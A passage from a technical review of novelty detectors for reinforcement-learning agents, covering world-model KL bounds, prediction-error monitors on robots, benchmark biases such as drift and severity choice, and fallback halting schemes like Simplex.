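The 2025 version added 12 changes to four Atari games and 32 tests in the DeepMind Control suite. The control tests used a simulated walker, humanoid, cart with a pole and four-legged robot. Zollicoffer and colleagues changed the size or mass of a body part, added noise to the observations, increased friction or stiffened the joints, each at a low and a high strength.

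The poster for *Do World Models Already Have Built-In Anomaly Detection?* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues) reports faster detection with fewer false alarms on average, but the individual results are more uneven. The detector's AUROC was close to chance for increased damping in the four-legged robot's joints. Slightly stiffer joints may change the next observation so little that the prediction remains good. The bound detected novelty more slowly than RIQN in Cartpole, perhaps because such a simple system is easy to forecast without a world model.

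The longest delay was in Boxing, where the alarm came an average of 52.6 steps after the agent first tried to use an arm that had stopped working. A punch that fails to extend changes only a few pixels for a moment, so the model can register it as one of many small surprises in a fight. Another 50 steps under the old policy could be far too many for a machine with a failed actuator.

Several of the Atari changes would give an operator no reason to stop the agent, because its existing policy may do as well as before or better. In Seaquest, the player's submarine has unlimited oxygen, or its enemies disappear. In Freeway, all the cars turn black. Detecting these changes is a success under the paper's definition of novelty, but it would count against a system built to halt the agent.

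In the control tasks with altered bodies or friction, the change was present from step 1, when a world model's history is still arbitrary and its first predictions are poor. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the scores of both their detectors tended to be higher in the first few steps of an episode, then dropped quickly. An alarm caused by this start-up effect would look like an instant detection. Results for changes that begin later, such as sensor noise from step 30, don't have this problem.

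The bound adds little computation. The agent already needs the estimate in order to act, and it computes the blank history's distribution only once because that history never changes. Each step then adds the prediction, a second estimate with the history blanked, and three divergences. By comparison, PP-Mare decodes two pictures, and RIQN runs an ensemble of separate networks for every feature.

The policy's own uncertainty seems to be a poor substitute for the surprise as a novelty signal. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the surprise was only weakly related to the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy gives similar probabilities to many actions. This held throughout training, whether or not the detector reported a novelty, so the policy chose its actions about as decisively even when the world model was badly wrong.

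### The false positive rate

For MiniGrid, the earlier version reports a false positive rate of at most $10^{-4}$ percent for the KL bound. The rate is almost certainly per step, though that version doesn't say so, because the experiments recorded every time step at which a detector reported novelty, and an appendix plots the image-based methods' false alarms as the percentage of transitions flagged in the training environment.

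The size of the false-alarm rate is unclear. The text gives it as $10^{-4}$ percent, or one false alarm in a million steps. The caption of the corresponding graph says only that values below $10^{-4}$ are cut off, without a percent sign. If that number is a proportion, the limit is one false alarm in 10,000 steps. For a task with 500-step episodes and independent false alarms, the lower rate would cause one needless halt in 2,000 episodes, and the higher rate would cause one in about 20.

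A test of ordinary size can't confirm the more favourable reading. If the nominal test also had 50,000 steps, a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.002%, 20 times the reported limit, so the result would have to mean that no alarms occurred. Zero alarms in 50,000 independent steps are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.006% per step, or about 3% of 500-step episodes. Steps within an episode are correlated, so the uncertainty is larger.

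Even a 3% false-alarm rate would be excellent compared with RIQN's, which Danesh and Fern themselves considered far too high. But MiniGrid has little randomness, which makes detection easier. In a warehouse, an operator would have to measure the rate per episode before relying on the bound.

The start-up effect also makes the usual conversion from per-step to per-episode false-alarm rates unreliable. If all false alarms fall on the first step, the number of needless halts depends on the number of episodes, regardless of their length. Ignoring the first few steps would remove these alarms but leave the agent unguarded during those steps. Setting a separate threshold for each early step would be safer.

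### When the agent never looked

Like other dynamics models, a world model can set off an alarm in places the agent rarely visited in training. The problem grows as the policy improves, because the model trains alongside the policy and receives less and less data from outside the best routes.

DoorKey shows how easily this happens. The agent always starts on the left and has no reason to turn around after going through the door, so the model's training data contains almost no images of the back of the door. If the agent later starts on the right, it sees the back of the door and the surprise rises, even though the door was there throughout training.

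In a MiniGrid test with a fake goal, this effect reduced the accuracy of the KL bound to 0.49. Zollicoffer and colleagues then trained another agent that started from either side of the door. With this agent, the bound's accuracy was 0.91, because the detector no longer flagged the view from behind the door.

They leave open whether the original alarm was a mistake. When the goal is to halt the agent, it often wouldn't be, because the policy may also perform poorly on the unfamiliar side. Starting the agent on both sides in training also fixes this, because the policy gets the same wider training as the model.

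This remedy worked only because the designers knew that the agent might start on the right. Zollicoffer and colleagues concede this and keep the assumption that nobody can anticipate the novelties.

Coverage matters even more when an agent plans, because it uses its world model to try out actions before taking one, so the model's errors directly affect its choice. Jing and Boularias (2025) state in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* that most current visual world models need training data covering nearly all states and actions, or their predictions diverge in use. They add a separate autoencoder as a novelty detector to make planning less dependent on the model's quality. This is a sensible precaution, since a model that is wrong about an unexplored area gives a poor indication of its own reliability there.

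### How far the method is free of hyperparameters

According to the poster, the method calculates its bound "without additional hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are settings that designers choose, rather than values learned from data, such as an alarm threshold or the width of an averaging window. The claim is correct in the narrow sense that the rule compares two quantities from the same model, so nobody has to pick a number. If a task produces larger divergences throughout, both quantities can grow together, whereas a fixed threshold can't adjust.

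Choices still have to be made, mostly when training the world model. The number of latent variables, the weight on the KL term and the balance between prediction and estimate all influence the four distributions. Zollicoffer and colleagues used DreamerV2's defaults and suggest that varying them could show how sensitive the bound is. The length of training also matters, because the bound flagged every new input as novel early in training and became usable only as the predictions improved.

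The designer must also choose a vector to stand in for "no history". A vector of zeros is natural in DreamerV2, but another network may need a different one. The 2023 version also included an optional term for environments with little randomness, with a weight $\lambda$ that the designer had to set.

The bound has no adjustable threshold, so if it stops a machine too often, the operator can't accept slower detection in exchange for fewer false alarms, as they could with CUSUM. One remedy would be to subtract the bound from the surprise and set a threshold on the difference by conformal calibration on whole nominal episodes. The method could then no longer be described as having no settings, but it would keep its useful part, a reference level that changes from step to step.

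### Transformers, diffusion and DreamerV3

The bound is easy to compute in Dreamer because the model separates history, prediction and estimate. Other world models are structured differently, and Zollicoffer and colleagues made a first attempt to adapt their detectors to two of them.

IRIS uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and represents each image as a sequence of discrete symbols. Because IRIS has no single history vector to replace with zeros, the adapted detector switches off the cache in which the transformer keeps its earlier computations. To leave out the image, it substitutes a zero vector. It also changes the first term on the right of the bound, which now measures how far the blank history is from the image-only distribution instead of from the full estimate. With the numbers in the table above, that would lower the bound from 0.331 to 0.156. The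 original derivation doesn't cover this version, since the entropies no longer cancel. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the experiment as brief and leave better detection in IRIS to future work.

Diamond is a diffusion model that generates the next image by removing noise step by step, given earlier images and actions. It works mainly with pixels, so it has no compact distribution for computing a KL divergence. The detector for Diamond is a form of PP-Mare and, like PP-Mare, handles small objects poorly. The latent-state bound therefore doesn't apply to every good world model.

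DreamerV3 looks like the easiest case, because it keeps the structure of DreamerV2. But its training changes an assumption behind the bound. The loss for the prediction is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)$$

Once the surprise falls below 1 nat, the loss is constant, so training no longer pushes the surprise lower. *VIGOR* (2026) explains that this floor helps prevent the model from learning representations that are predictable but carry little information. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) specifies that the floor applies to the sum over all the latent variables rather than to each one separately.

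The argument for the bound assumes that training drives the surprise towards zero, but DreamerV3's training allows a nominal surprise of almost 1 nat. Whether this causes false alarms depends on the size of the bound's right side. With 32 variables of 32 values each, a blank history that gives all values equal probability could be up to $32\ln 32$, or about 111 nats, away from the estimate, and 1 nat is negligible by comparison. In a simple task where most of the variables carry no information, the right side could be small enough for 1 nat to matter.

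*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, supports the signal but not the bound. The group added noise of increasing strength to DreamerV3's observations in a driving simulator and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation tasks with hazards, and sampled 15,000 steps at each strength. DreamerV3's surprise rose with the noise.

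To decide when to reject an image, however, they used a different rule, a threshold five standard deviations above the average reconstruction error in the normal environment. They applied the same idea to Cosmos, a large diffusion-based video model, using the difference between the predicted and actual frames as the score. The results show that prediction errors are informative in very different world models. However, they are not a replication of the KL bound, and they concern corrupted sensors, which are easier to recognise than a lock that has changed.

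### Prediction errors on real robots

Fabian Domberg and Georg Schildbach use DreamerV3 more directly in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025). The world model predicts the next 15 or 16 steps. Once those steps have happened, the detector averages the absolute differences between the predicted and actual sensor readings, and does the same for rewards. The detector is meant to trigger an emergency stop when the error passes a threshold.

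In the experiments, the error responded clearly to large disturbances. When Domberg and Schildbach increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walker, the walker kept falling, and the error rose with each fall. They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick. The error peaked, then returned to its earlier level once the aircraft regained its balance, so the blow was an anomaly rather than a novelty.

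A constant threshold can miss a fault when the normal error varies between stages of a task. In one simulation, a robot arm picks up a ball, carries it to a target and holds it there. With nothing wrong, the smoothed error peaked at about 1.5 during the pickup and was about 0.4 during the hold. When Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of the elbow during the hold, the error rose to about 1.0. This was more than double the normal error for that stage, but a threshold set above 1.5 would have missed it. The error in the predicted reward also rose sharply and could have been used to trigger the alarm.

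*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, by the same two researchers, continues this work, but an alarm triggers further learning instead of a stop. The detector computes a rolling mean and standard deviation for both the observation error and the reward error, and reports a change if either error is more than three standard deviations from its mean.

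In simulation, the rule reacted to damaged joints in a walker and to weakened motors in one leg of ANYmal, a four-legged industrial robot. In the third test, a one-tenth-scale car moved from the simulator to a real track. The observation error surged at once and the reward dropped soon after, so an operator would have been warned before the car had lost much reward.

After the car had adapted, Domberg and Schildbach put socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error hardly changed. The error for the car's turning rate had a clear peak, which was hidden when it was averaged with the errors for all the other readings.

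Averaging errors across readings can hide a large fault in one of them. Suppose a robot has 20 readings whose errors vary independently, and a fault raises one error by four standard deviations. The average of the 20 rises by 4/20 = 0.2, and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22. The fault therefore raises the average by only 0.9 of its standard deviations, too little to cross a limit of three. Checking every reading separately would catch the fault, but would create 20 chances of a false alarm per step instead of one. In the 2025 paper, Domberg and Schildbach found changes that were indistinguishable from noise in the overall error, and recommended watching single readings or groups of them.

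The study monitors both observation error and reward error because neither is enough alone. Observation error doesn't show whether a change affects the task, as the socks illustrate, and rewards may be sparse or delayed. When rewards are sparse, reward error can also make a harmless mistake in timing look more serious than a failure. Suppose the model firmly predicts the goal reward of 1, but one step too early. Over a 15-step horizon, it is wrong at two steps, so the average error is 2/15. If the reward never comes, the model is wrong at only one step, and the average error is at first only 1/15.

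Three standard deviations may be a reasonable limit for a system that learns after an alarm, but it is low for one that halts. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, one step in 370 would fall outside the limit. The model car makes 20 decisions per second, so each of the two signals would cause a false alarm about every 18 seconds. But the errors come from overlapping 15-step windows, so the false alarms would cluster, with longer gaps between clusters. The study gives no false alarm rate to check this against.

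Domberg and Schildbach warn that prediction error does not directly measure danger. They point out that for a car, an error along the road is easier to correct than one across it, so a monitor could give sideways errors more weight. The KL surprise has the same limitation, since harmless changes such as repainted walls can also raise it. An operator who wants to halt the agent only for dangerous changes has to add knowledge of the task, which neither the bound nor the residuals contain.

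## What controlled comparisons show

Most of the detectors described so far come from separate papers, each with its own tasks, changes and thresholds, so their published scores don't show which one works best. To compare detectors under the same conditions, Mittag and colleagues released *OOD-RL-Bench* in July 2026. Its first results cover one trained policy, eight detectors and nine changes.

### One lander and nine changes

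The policy plays LunarLander, steering a small craft down to a landing pad. At each step it receives eight numbers, such as the craft's height, speed and tilt, and either fires one of three engines or does nothing. It earned an average return of about 230 over 30 episodes, which means it had solved the task. Mittag and colleagues trained all eight detectors on the same 30 nominal episodes, then ran them on 20 altered episodes for each change. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and the change began at step 166.

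Earlier sections covered six of the detectors: Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, an autoencoder, ensemble disagreement, CUSUM and PEDM. The time-series detector calculates statistics such as the mean, spread and slope over a window of recent readings. The Lyapunov detector finds the stretch of nominal flight most similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two diverge.

For five of the changes, the testers recorded the policy flying a normal episode and then edited the readings. They made the other four in the live simulator during the flight. Editing a recording would not work for a stuck engine, because the recorded craft would still respond to every command. When the engine sticks in the live simulator, the craft goes off course, the policy responds, and the detectors score the resulting flight.

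Editing recordings is a reasonable way to imitate a faulty sensor, but the craft in an edited recording still lands exactly as before, whereas a policy running live would act on the false readings and might crash. The tests therefore omit any evidence that the policy's reaction would have produced, and they can't show whether the agent needed to stop.

| Change | Where the testers made it | Best detector | AUROC |
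|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every reading | Recording | Time-series | 0.999 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Recording | Time-series | 0.998 |
| Some readings swap values between steps | Recording | Time-series | 0.999 |
| All readings shift and vary more | Recording | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Readings arrive up to ten steps late | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 |
| An engine command sticks | Live simulator | Kernel density | 0.919 |
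| Every movement becomes larger | Live simulator | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Movements become larger only when the main engine fires | Live simulator | PEDM | 0.636 |
| Movements grow gradually over 200 steps | Live simulator | PEDM | 0.869 |

### Why some changes are easier to detect

A lander's readings normally change smoothly. Noise, missing values and swapped values all make them jump, which shows up clearly in a window of recent steps. Swapping leaves each individual value normal, but a lander can't be high up, near the ground and high up again in three consecutive steps. Swapping also breaks the correlations between readings.

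Kernel density did best when all the readings shifted, because it measures how common a reading was in training. It also did best on the stuck engine, which soon pushes the craft into unusual positions. Mittag and colleagues caution that the detector responds only to where the craft ends up, so it doesn't diagnose the engine.

Delayed readings still form a normal sequence, so the delay can be detected only from a mismatch between the readings and the agent's latest action. That mismatch is small when the craft moves slowly or repeats the same action.

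The change tied to the main engine had the lowest score, partly because the benchmark labels every step after the change as altered, including those on which the main engine is off. If the engine fires on 30% of steps, a detector that ranks all of those steps above every nominal step but can only guess on the rest gets an AUROC of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Such a detector could still be excellent for halting, which needs only one early alarm. PEDM had a similar score of 0.636 but did not raise an early alarm.

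PEDM had the highest average AUROC over the nine changes, 0.874, followed by the time-series detector at 0.839 and kernel density at 0.730. The order depends on which changes the testers include. In their study of transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies for LunarLander and compared detectors on noise, missing readings, shifted readings and a stuck engine. The time-series detector averaged 0.913 in those tests and PEDM 0.885. PEDM was ahead again, 0.790 to 0.723, when every movement became larger. An operator who expects a particular fault should therefore choose a detector by its result for that fault rather than its average.

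### Alarms that come late or mean little

For the first four changes in the table, the best detector raised the alarm within one step on average. The other five were much harder to turn into a timely alarm:

| Change | Best detector by AUROC | False alarms per step when it catches 95% of altered steps | Its delay in steps | Shortest delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck engine | Kernel density | 51% | 45 | 32 (Mahalanobis) |
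| Larger movements | PEDM | 17% | 297 | 27 (time-series) |
| Gradual growth | PEDM | 49% | 326 | 81 (time-series) |
| Late readings | PEDM | 85% | 323 | 73 (time-series) |
| Main engine only | PEDM | 88% | 334 | 146 (CUSUM) |

The false alarm rates and the delays come from different thresholds. For the false alarm rates, the testers chose the threshold afterwards, using the altered episodes. For the delays, they used each detector's own threshold, set in advance on nominal data. The longest possible delay is 334 steps, so PEDM evidently never raised the alarm when the main engine was at fault.

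A detector can also have a short delay without being able to tell novel conditions from normal ones. The time-series detector reacted fastest to late readings, but its AUROC for them was 0.533, barely better than chance. A detector that raised alarms at random on 1.4% of steps would have about the same average delay. CUSUM reacted fastest to the main-engine fault, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance.

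PEDM's long delays come largely from its strict threshold, which is set at the highest nominal score. With the looser threshold used in the irreversibility study, its average delay was 12.5 steps, though that study also tested different faults. The strict threshold often lets the old policy fly almost to the end of the episode, but the looser one raises about 25 false alarms in 500 nominal steps.

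A detector can rank steps well and still raise the alarm late. Suppose 100 steps follow a fault, and the craft touches down on the last one. In a nominal episode, the score is 1 during the flight and 10 at touchdown, because contact with the ground is hard to predict. The fault adds 2 to every score, making them 3 during the flight and 12 at touchdown. A randomly chosen altered step outscores a randomly chosen nominal one 99% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. But the highest nominal score is 10, and the altered episode doesn't cross a threshold at that level until the craft lands. A threshold that varies with time could detect the fault immediately.

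Zollicoffer and colleagues found the same gap in their tests of RIQN, which forecasts each sensor feature from earlier observations. When they made the Atari game Kangaroo harder, RIQN's AUROC was at least 0.99, but its alarm was off by 94 steps on average. In a cart-and-pole task with altered damping, the AUROC was only 0.520 and the average delay error was 1.7 steps. RIQN's false alarm rate in that task reached 68%, and a detector that sounded at random at that rate would take about 1.5 steps to raise an alarm, so the short delay is not evidence of good detection.

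A better test for halting would set the threshold so that, for example, 5% of nominal episodes contain a false alarm, and then count how many altered episodes the detector stops before a deadline. The deadline would depend on the hazard, since a lander may have a hundred steps left when it is high above the ground but only ten when it is close. AUROC and the false alarm rate per step can't provide this count, because neither reflects when in an episode the high scores occur.

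### How drift imitates detection

Many older evaluations compare the scores after a change with the scores before it in the same episode. This gives the wrong answer if the scores would have risen without the change. For example, a detector could use the current step number as its score. Every step after the change would then score higher than every step before it, giving a perfect AUROC of 1 even though the score contains no information about the environment.

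Real novelty scores can drift even when nothing is wrong. A learned model may predict free flight well but contact with the ground badly, so its errors grow towards the end of an episode. In a test that compares late steps with early ones, a normal landing will then look like evidence of a fault.

Matched-time scoring removes this effect. For every altered episode, the testers also run a nominal twin with the same random seed. They compare the scores after the change with the twin's scores at the same steps, such as step 300 in both. The clock gives both episodes the same scores, so its AUROC drops to 0.5.

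The Lyapunov detector was partly tracking elapsed time. Its average AUROC in *OOD-RL-Bench* was 0.90 with the ordinary comparison and 0.54 with matched times. PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874, so most of its apparent ability was real.

A simple check for drift is to run the ordinary comparison on episodes in which nothing changed, labelling the steps after 166 as if a change had occurred. An unbiased detector should get about 0.5. The Lyapunov detector got 0.812, and five others, including PEDM, got between 0.64 and 0.68. Kernel density got 0.376, so its scores tended to fall during a normal episode, perhaps because the craft settles into a common position. With a detector like this, the ordinary comparison can hide real detections.

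Mittag and colleagues also calculate a corrected AUROC by subtracting the result of this check and adding 0.5. They use it only as a diagnostic, which is sensible because the correction can lower a good detector's score. If a detector separates altered from nominal steps perfectly but scores 0.68 on unchanged episodes, its corrected AUROC is 1 − 0.68 + 0.5 = 0.82.

The irreversibility study repeated the check with fifteen detectors in six environments. Eight detectors, including PEDM and the study's own method, ACTI, reported a change in episodes that had none. Ensemble disagreement passed this time, although it was among the five detectors that drifted in LunarLander, so the bias depends on the task as well as the detector.

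Drift can also distort conclusions about why a method works. In a pilot with one policy and the ordinary comparison, giving the model the agent's actions seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. In the main study, which used matched times and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.01. Matched times may not account for the whole difference, because the number of policies also changed.

To check whether matching erases real evidence, Mittag and colleagues swapped the labels "altered" and "nominal" at random in blocks of 25 steps and recalculated the AUROC. They did this 1,000 times. All fifteen detectors did significantly better with the true labels than with the swapped ones. Swapping in blocks keeps neighbouring scores together, so the test doesn't treat each step as independent.

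Matched-time scoring makes the comparison fair but doesn't improve the detector. An operator has no undisturbed copy of a real flight to compare against, so a score that rises before every landing will still cause false alarms in deployment. The detector itself has to correct for the stage of the episode.

### Choosing how severe a change should be

Almost any detector looks good if the change is severe enough. *OOD-RL-Bench* includes a test of PEDM in which the testers enlarged every movement by different amounts:

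| Size of each movement compared with normal | AUROC | False alarms per step when PEDM catches 95% of altered steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 0.608 | 70% |
| 1.3 times | 0.714 | 56% |
| 1.6 times | 0.826 | 40% |
| 1.9 times | 0.882 | 29% |
| 2.2 times | 0.927 | 17% |

The benchmark's main result for this change, 0.927, comes from the most severe setting listed, where movements are more than twice their normal size.

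Researchers who see these results before choosing a severity can make a detector look nearly useless or very good, and can favour their own method over a rival. In the irreversibility study, ACTI led PEDM by almost 0.1 at the weakest severity and by only 0.01 to 0.02 at the strongest ones. Both comparisons are correct, but reporting only one would be misleading.

Mittag and colleagues therefore set the severities in that study without running any detector. They measured how much each fault altered the data, for example how far the readings moved from those of the nominal twin. They then chose five levels for each fault in each environment, with effects of about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest they could achieve. They excluded a fault if its effect shrank as the setting increased, if they couldn't find five distinct levels, or if it made the simulator unstable.

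This prevents favouritism but excludes some faults. Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 passed, and only four of the nine faults passed in all six environments. Mittag and colleagues had planned to require at least six faults per environment but lowered the minimum to four after seeing which combinations passed and before testing any detector. Late readings and action-dependent dynamics, the two hardest faults in LunarLander, each failed to pass in four of the six environments. The main averages leave both out, so they cover an easier set of faults than the original benchmark.

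Late readings failed because a longer delay sometimes changed the data less. One likely reason is that running robots repeat their movements, so readings delayed by a full stride look almost current. The same level can also be more dangerous for one fault than for another. At 60% of its largest effect, a sensor fault may be harmless, while a stuck motor may topple the robot.

Earlier studies chose their changes by incompatible rules. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro kept only changes that made the agent fail, while Danesh and Fern left out those that made it crash soon afterwards. AUROC scores for different detectors therefore can't be compared directly across the two studies.

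### Whether the change is dangerous

In both of their studies, Mittag and colleagues count every step after a change as altered, whether or not the change puts the agent at risk. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher, Herd and colleagues (2024) compared several detectors and examined what they contribute to the safety of the whole system. Their experiments showed that it is hard in practice to tell harmless unfamiliar events from potentially unsafe ones. They also report that standard evaluations can lead to misleading conclusions, depending on how testers define an unknown event.

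Suppose testers repaint the gridworld's walls in 50 episodes and add lava in another 50, and a detector raises the alarm in all 100. All the alarms are correct if every change counts as a novelty, but half are false if only dangerous changes count. The detector's behavior is the same under both definitions, but an operator who wants to avoid needless halts would judge it very differently under each.

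### What nobody has tested

All of these comparisons took place in simulators. *OOD-RL-Bench* used a single policy, so its results may partly reflect behavior specific to that policy. The irreversibility study is stronger in this respect because it used ten policies per environment. It also treated each policy, rather than each episode, as one independent observation. But the testers introduced only one fault at a time, always a third of the way through the episode. Real machines can have several faults at once, and some wear out over months.

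Researchers also chose every change, although the detectors are meant for changes that nobody anticipates. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a risk of bias. They developed their two methods before they chose the Atari games and control tasks as test environments, which makes it less likely that they tailored the methods to the changes in those environments. They don't claim the same for MiniGrid. If a benchmark is public, later researchers can also adjust their detectors to its list of faults. Mittag and colleagues recommend testing on kinds of fault that the designers have never used.

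No published study has compared detectors of rewards, observations, transitions and latent states on the same task. Zollicoffer and colleagues come closest, comparing the KL bound, the difference between decoded images, and RIQN's forecasts on episodes from the same policy, but they included no reward test. *The Informational Cost of Agency* compared a reward monitor with only one other signal.

None of the fifteen detectors in the irreversibility study reads rewards either. In a side test, Mittag and colleagues changed only the reward. All fifteen detectors' scores stayed exactly the same, while the AUROC of a separate CUSUM on the reward rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew. This confirms that a detector can't respond to a signal it doesn't receive, but it doesn't show which signal would give the first warning when an engine fails.

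The existing tasks make a full comparison difficult. LunarLander gives frequent rewards, which suits a reward test, but the benchmark's policy has no world model whose latent state a detector could monitor. In DoorKey, the Dreamer agent has a world model, but the reward comes only at the goal. A fair comparison would need an agent with a world model and two versions of the same task, one with frequent rewards and one with a single reward at the end. Every detector would have to score the same episodes, with thresholds set to allow the same number of false alarms per episode.

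## What happens after the alarm

The comparisons so far all end when the detector raises the alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues, for example, logged every step at which the KL bound indicated a novelty, to imitate moments when an operator might halt the agent, but they let the old policy keep acting, so their results can't show whether a halt would have prevented harm. That depends on what the machine does after the alarm, and stopping many machines abruptly is dangerous.

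### Four ways to halt

Some agents have to keep acting for a while after the alarm in order to stop safely, and something other than the suspect policy should choose those actions. A drone that cuts its motors falls, a walking robot that locks its joints in mid-stride may topple over, and a car that brakes to a standstill in a motorway lane blocks the traffic behind it. An agent in a gridworld, by contrast, can usually just stand still. If nothing else in the grid moves, it can stay one cell from the lava indefinitely.

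| Kind of halt | Example | What has to be ready in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | A robot arm holds its position | Evidence that standing still is safe wherever the alarm may sound |
| Planned safe stop | A car pulls onto the hard shoulder | A place to stop, and a route there that the machine can still follow |
| Fallback controller | A drone hovers or lands under simpler software | A tested controller that is already running and has working sensors |
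| Human takeover | A remote operator steers a delivery robot | An available, informed person, and a way to keep the robot safe until they respond |

One halt can combine several of these. A drone might hover while an operator looks at its camera images, then land and switch off its motors.

Human takeover also requires a rule for when the agent should ask for help. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark for this decision, in which asking carries a penalty and the agent does not encounter the expert or the changed environment during training. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an agent in a changed version of the jumping game CoinRun asked for help when its action probabilities showed high uncertainty. This improved its performance even when it asked very rarely.

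But the expert in that experiment was a second program that had trained in the changed version and supplied an action on request. A human operator may never have seen the change and may need several seconds to understand it. The experiment is good evidence that timely expert help works, but it doesn't show that a person could provide it.

### How Simplex divides control

Simplex is a standard arrangement for using a fallback controller. Engineers first developed it to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. It works as follows:

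1. The advanced controller, which here is the trained policy, proposes an action. Designers build it for performance and don't have to prove that it is safe.
2. A decision module checks a safety condition, using the state of the machine and often the proposed action.
3. If the condition holds, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise, the module switches control to the backup.
4. The backup stabilises or stops the machine. The module can return control to the policy once the machine is safe again.

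*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the backup controller sacrifices performance for safety. A warehouse cart's backup doesn't need to deliver anything if it can reliably stop the cart. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The policy may be far better at the task than the backup, but it controls the machine only as long as the safety condition holds.

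The safety condition depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can still make the machine safe. Suppose the cart makes 20 decisions a second and moves towards a wall at 1 metre per second. Its backup cuts the motor, and friction then removes 10% of the speed at each step. The cart rolls another 0.5 metres, so at this speed it is recoverable only if the wall is farther away than that. The module has to switch to the backup slightly earlier, because the cart can travel 5 centimetres between decisions.

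If oil on the floor reduces the friction to 2% per step, the cart rolls 2.5 metres. A module that relies on the old figure and switches half a metre away will let the cart hit the wall at 0.8 metres per second. A novelty can therefore make both the policy and the backup unsafe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule is limited by how engineers characterise the recoverable region. A transition detector may flag the oil while the cart is still far from the wall, so the module could switch much earlier than usual.

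Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a balancing pendulum and a wheeled rover. They used the pendulum's equations of motion to conservatively estimate the recoverable region. Equations that cover every unsafe situation are hard to write for a rover, so they used a safety envelope, which can limit the rover's speed and how close it gets to obstacles. They report that the backup prevented faults caused by the learned controllers. They name out-of-distribution detection as another possible trigger but leave it to future work, so the experiments support the switching arrangement but not any novelty detector.

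The backup must also avoid sharing the policy's faults. Nesti and colleagues ran theirs in an isolated part of the same computer, which protects it if the neural network's software crashes, responds late or comes under attack. Isolation doesn't help if both controllers depend on the same dirty camera. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or sensors rather than copies of the same computation, since copies can share design faults.

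Frequent switching can itself make a machine unstable. One remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. For example, the cart's module might switch to the backup 0.6 metres from the wall but return control only when the cart is at least 1 metre away.

### The time budget

A halt prevents harm if it finishes in time:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

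Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the detection delay, $t_{\text{switch}}$ is the time the fallback needs to take control, $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the time the fallback needs to make the machine safe, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time the old policy would take to cause harm. Both $t_{\text{detect}}$ and $t_{\text{harm}}$ are measured from the moment the novelty can first be observed.

Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second and an unfamiliar hazard comes into view 8 metres ahead, so the time to harm is 4 seconds. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to switch and 2 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. At 20 steps a second, a detection delay of 50 steps takes 2.5 seconds. The total is 4.6 seconds, which is longer than the 4 seconds available. The delay could be at most 38 steps.

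For a moving robot this rule is stricter than necessary, because braking also postpones the collision. The robot covers 5.2 metres before it starts to brake and 2 metres while braking, so it stops 0.8 metres short of the hazard. Designers can use this extra margin if they know the distance and the brakes still work, but not for a hazard that doesn't depend on the robot's speed, such as an overheating battery.

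A check of whether the robot can stop in time should use a delay that the detector rarely exceeds, not the average, and should count missed novelties as failures. If half of the delays are 10 steps and half are 90, the average of 50 may fit within the time available even though the robot reaches the hazard in every slow case. A reward test that needs several failed episodes is too slow if the robot must stop within a few seconds.

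The time available for stopping may be nearly gone when the novelty becomes observable. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that approaches a hidden obstacle. The robot's world model no longer represents the obstacle and predicts a clear path, and a delay in carrying out commands then leaves too little time to stop. Slowing down near blind corners would help more in this case than a faster detector.

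### Preparing a fallback before the alarm

Choosing a safe place to stop also takes time. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, address this with a system called AESOP. They tested it on drones under model predictive control, which plans several seconds ahead and revises the plan at every step. AESOP works as follows:

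1. During normal flight, the planner calculates a route to the destination and at least one route to a recovery region, such as an open field. All the routes begin with the same action, so the next step can't cut off the fallback.
2. A fast detector compares a description of the current scene with descriptions from nominal flights.
3. After an alarm, a slower language model judges whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, chooses a recovery region. Meanwhile, the drone follows a path that keeps the available regions within reach, which generally means slowing down.
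4. The drone flies to the chosen region, or resumes its task if the language model judges the anomaly harmless.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the region that the language model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the language model's response time succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a route only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. These results are strong evidence for preparing the fallback in advance, but they don't measure whether the language model chose well.

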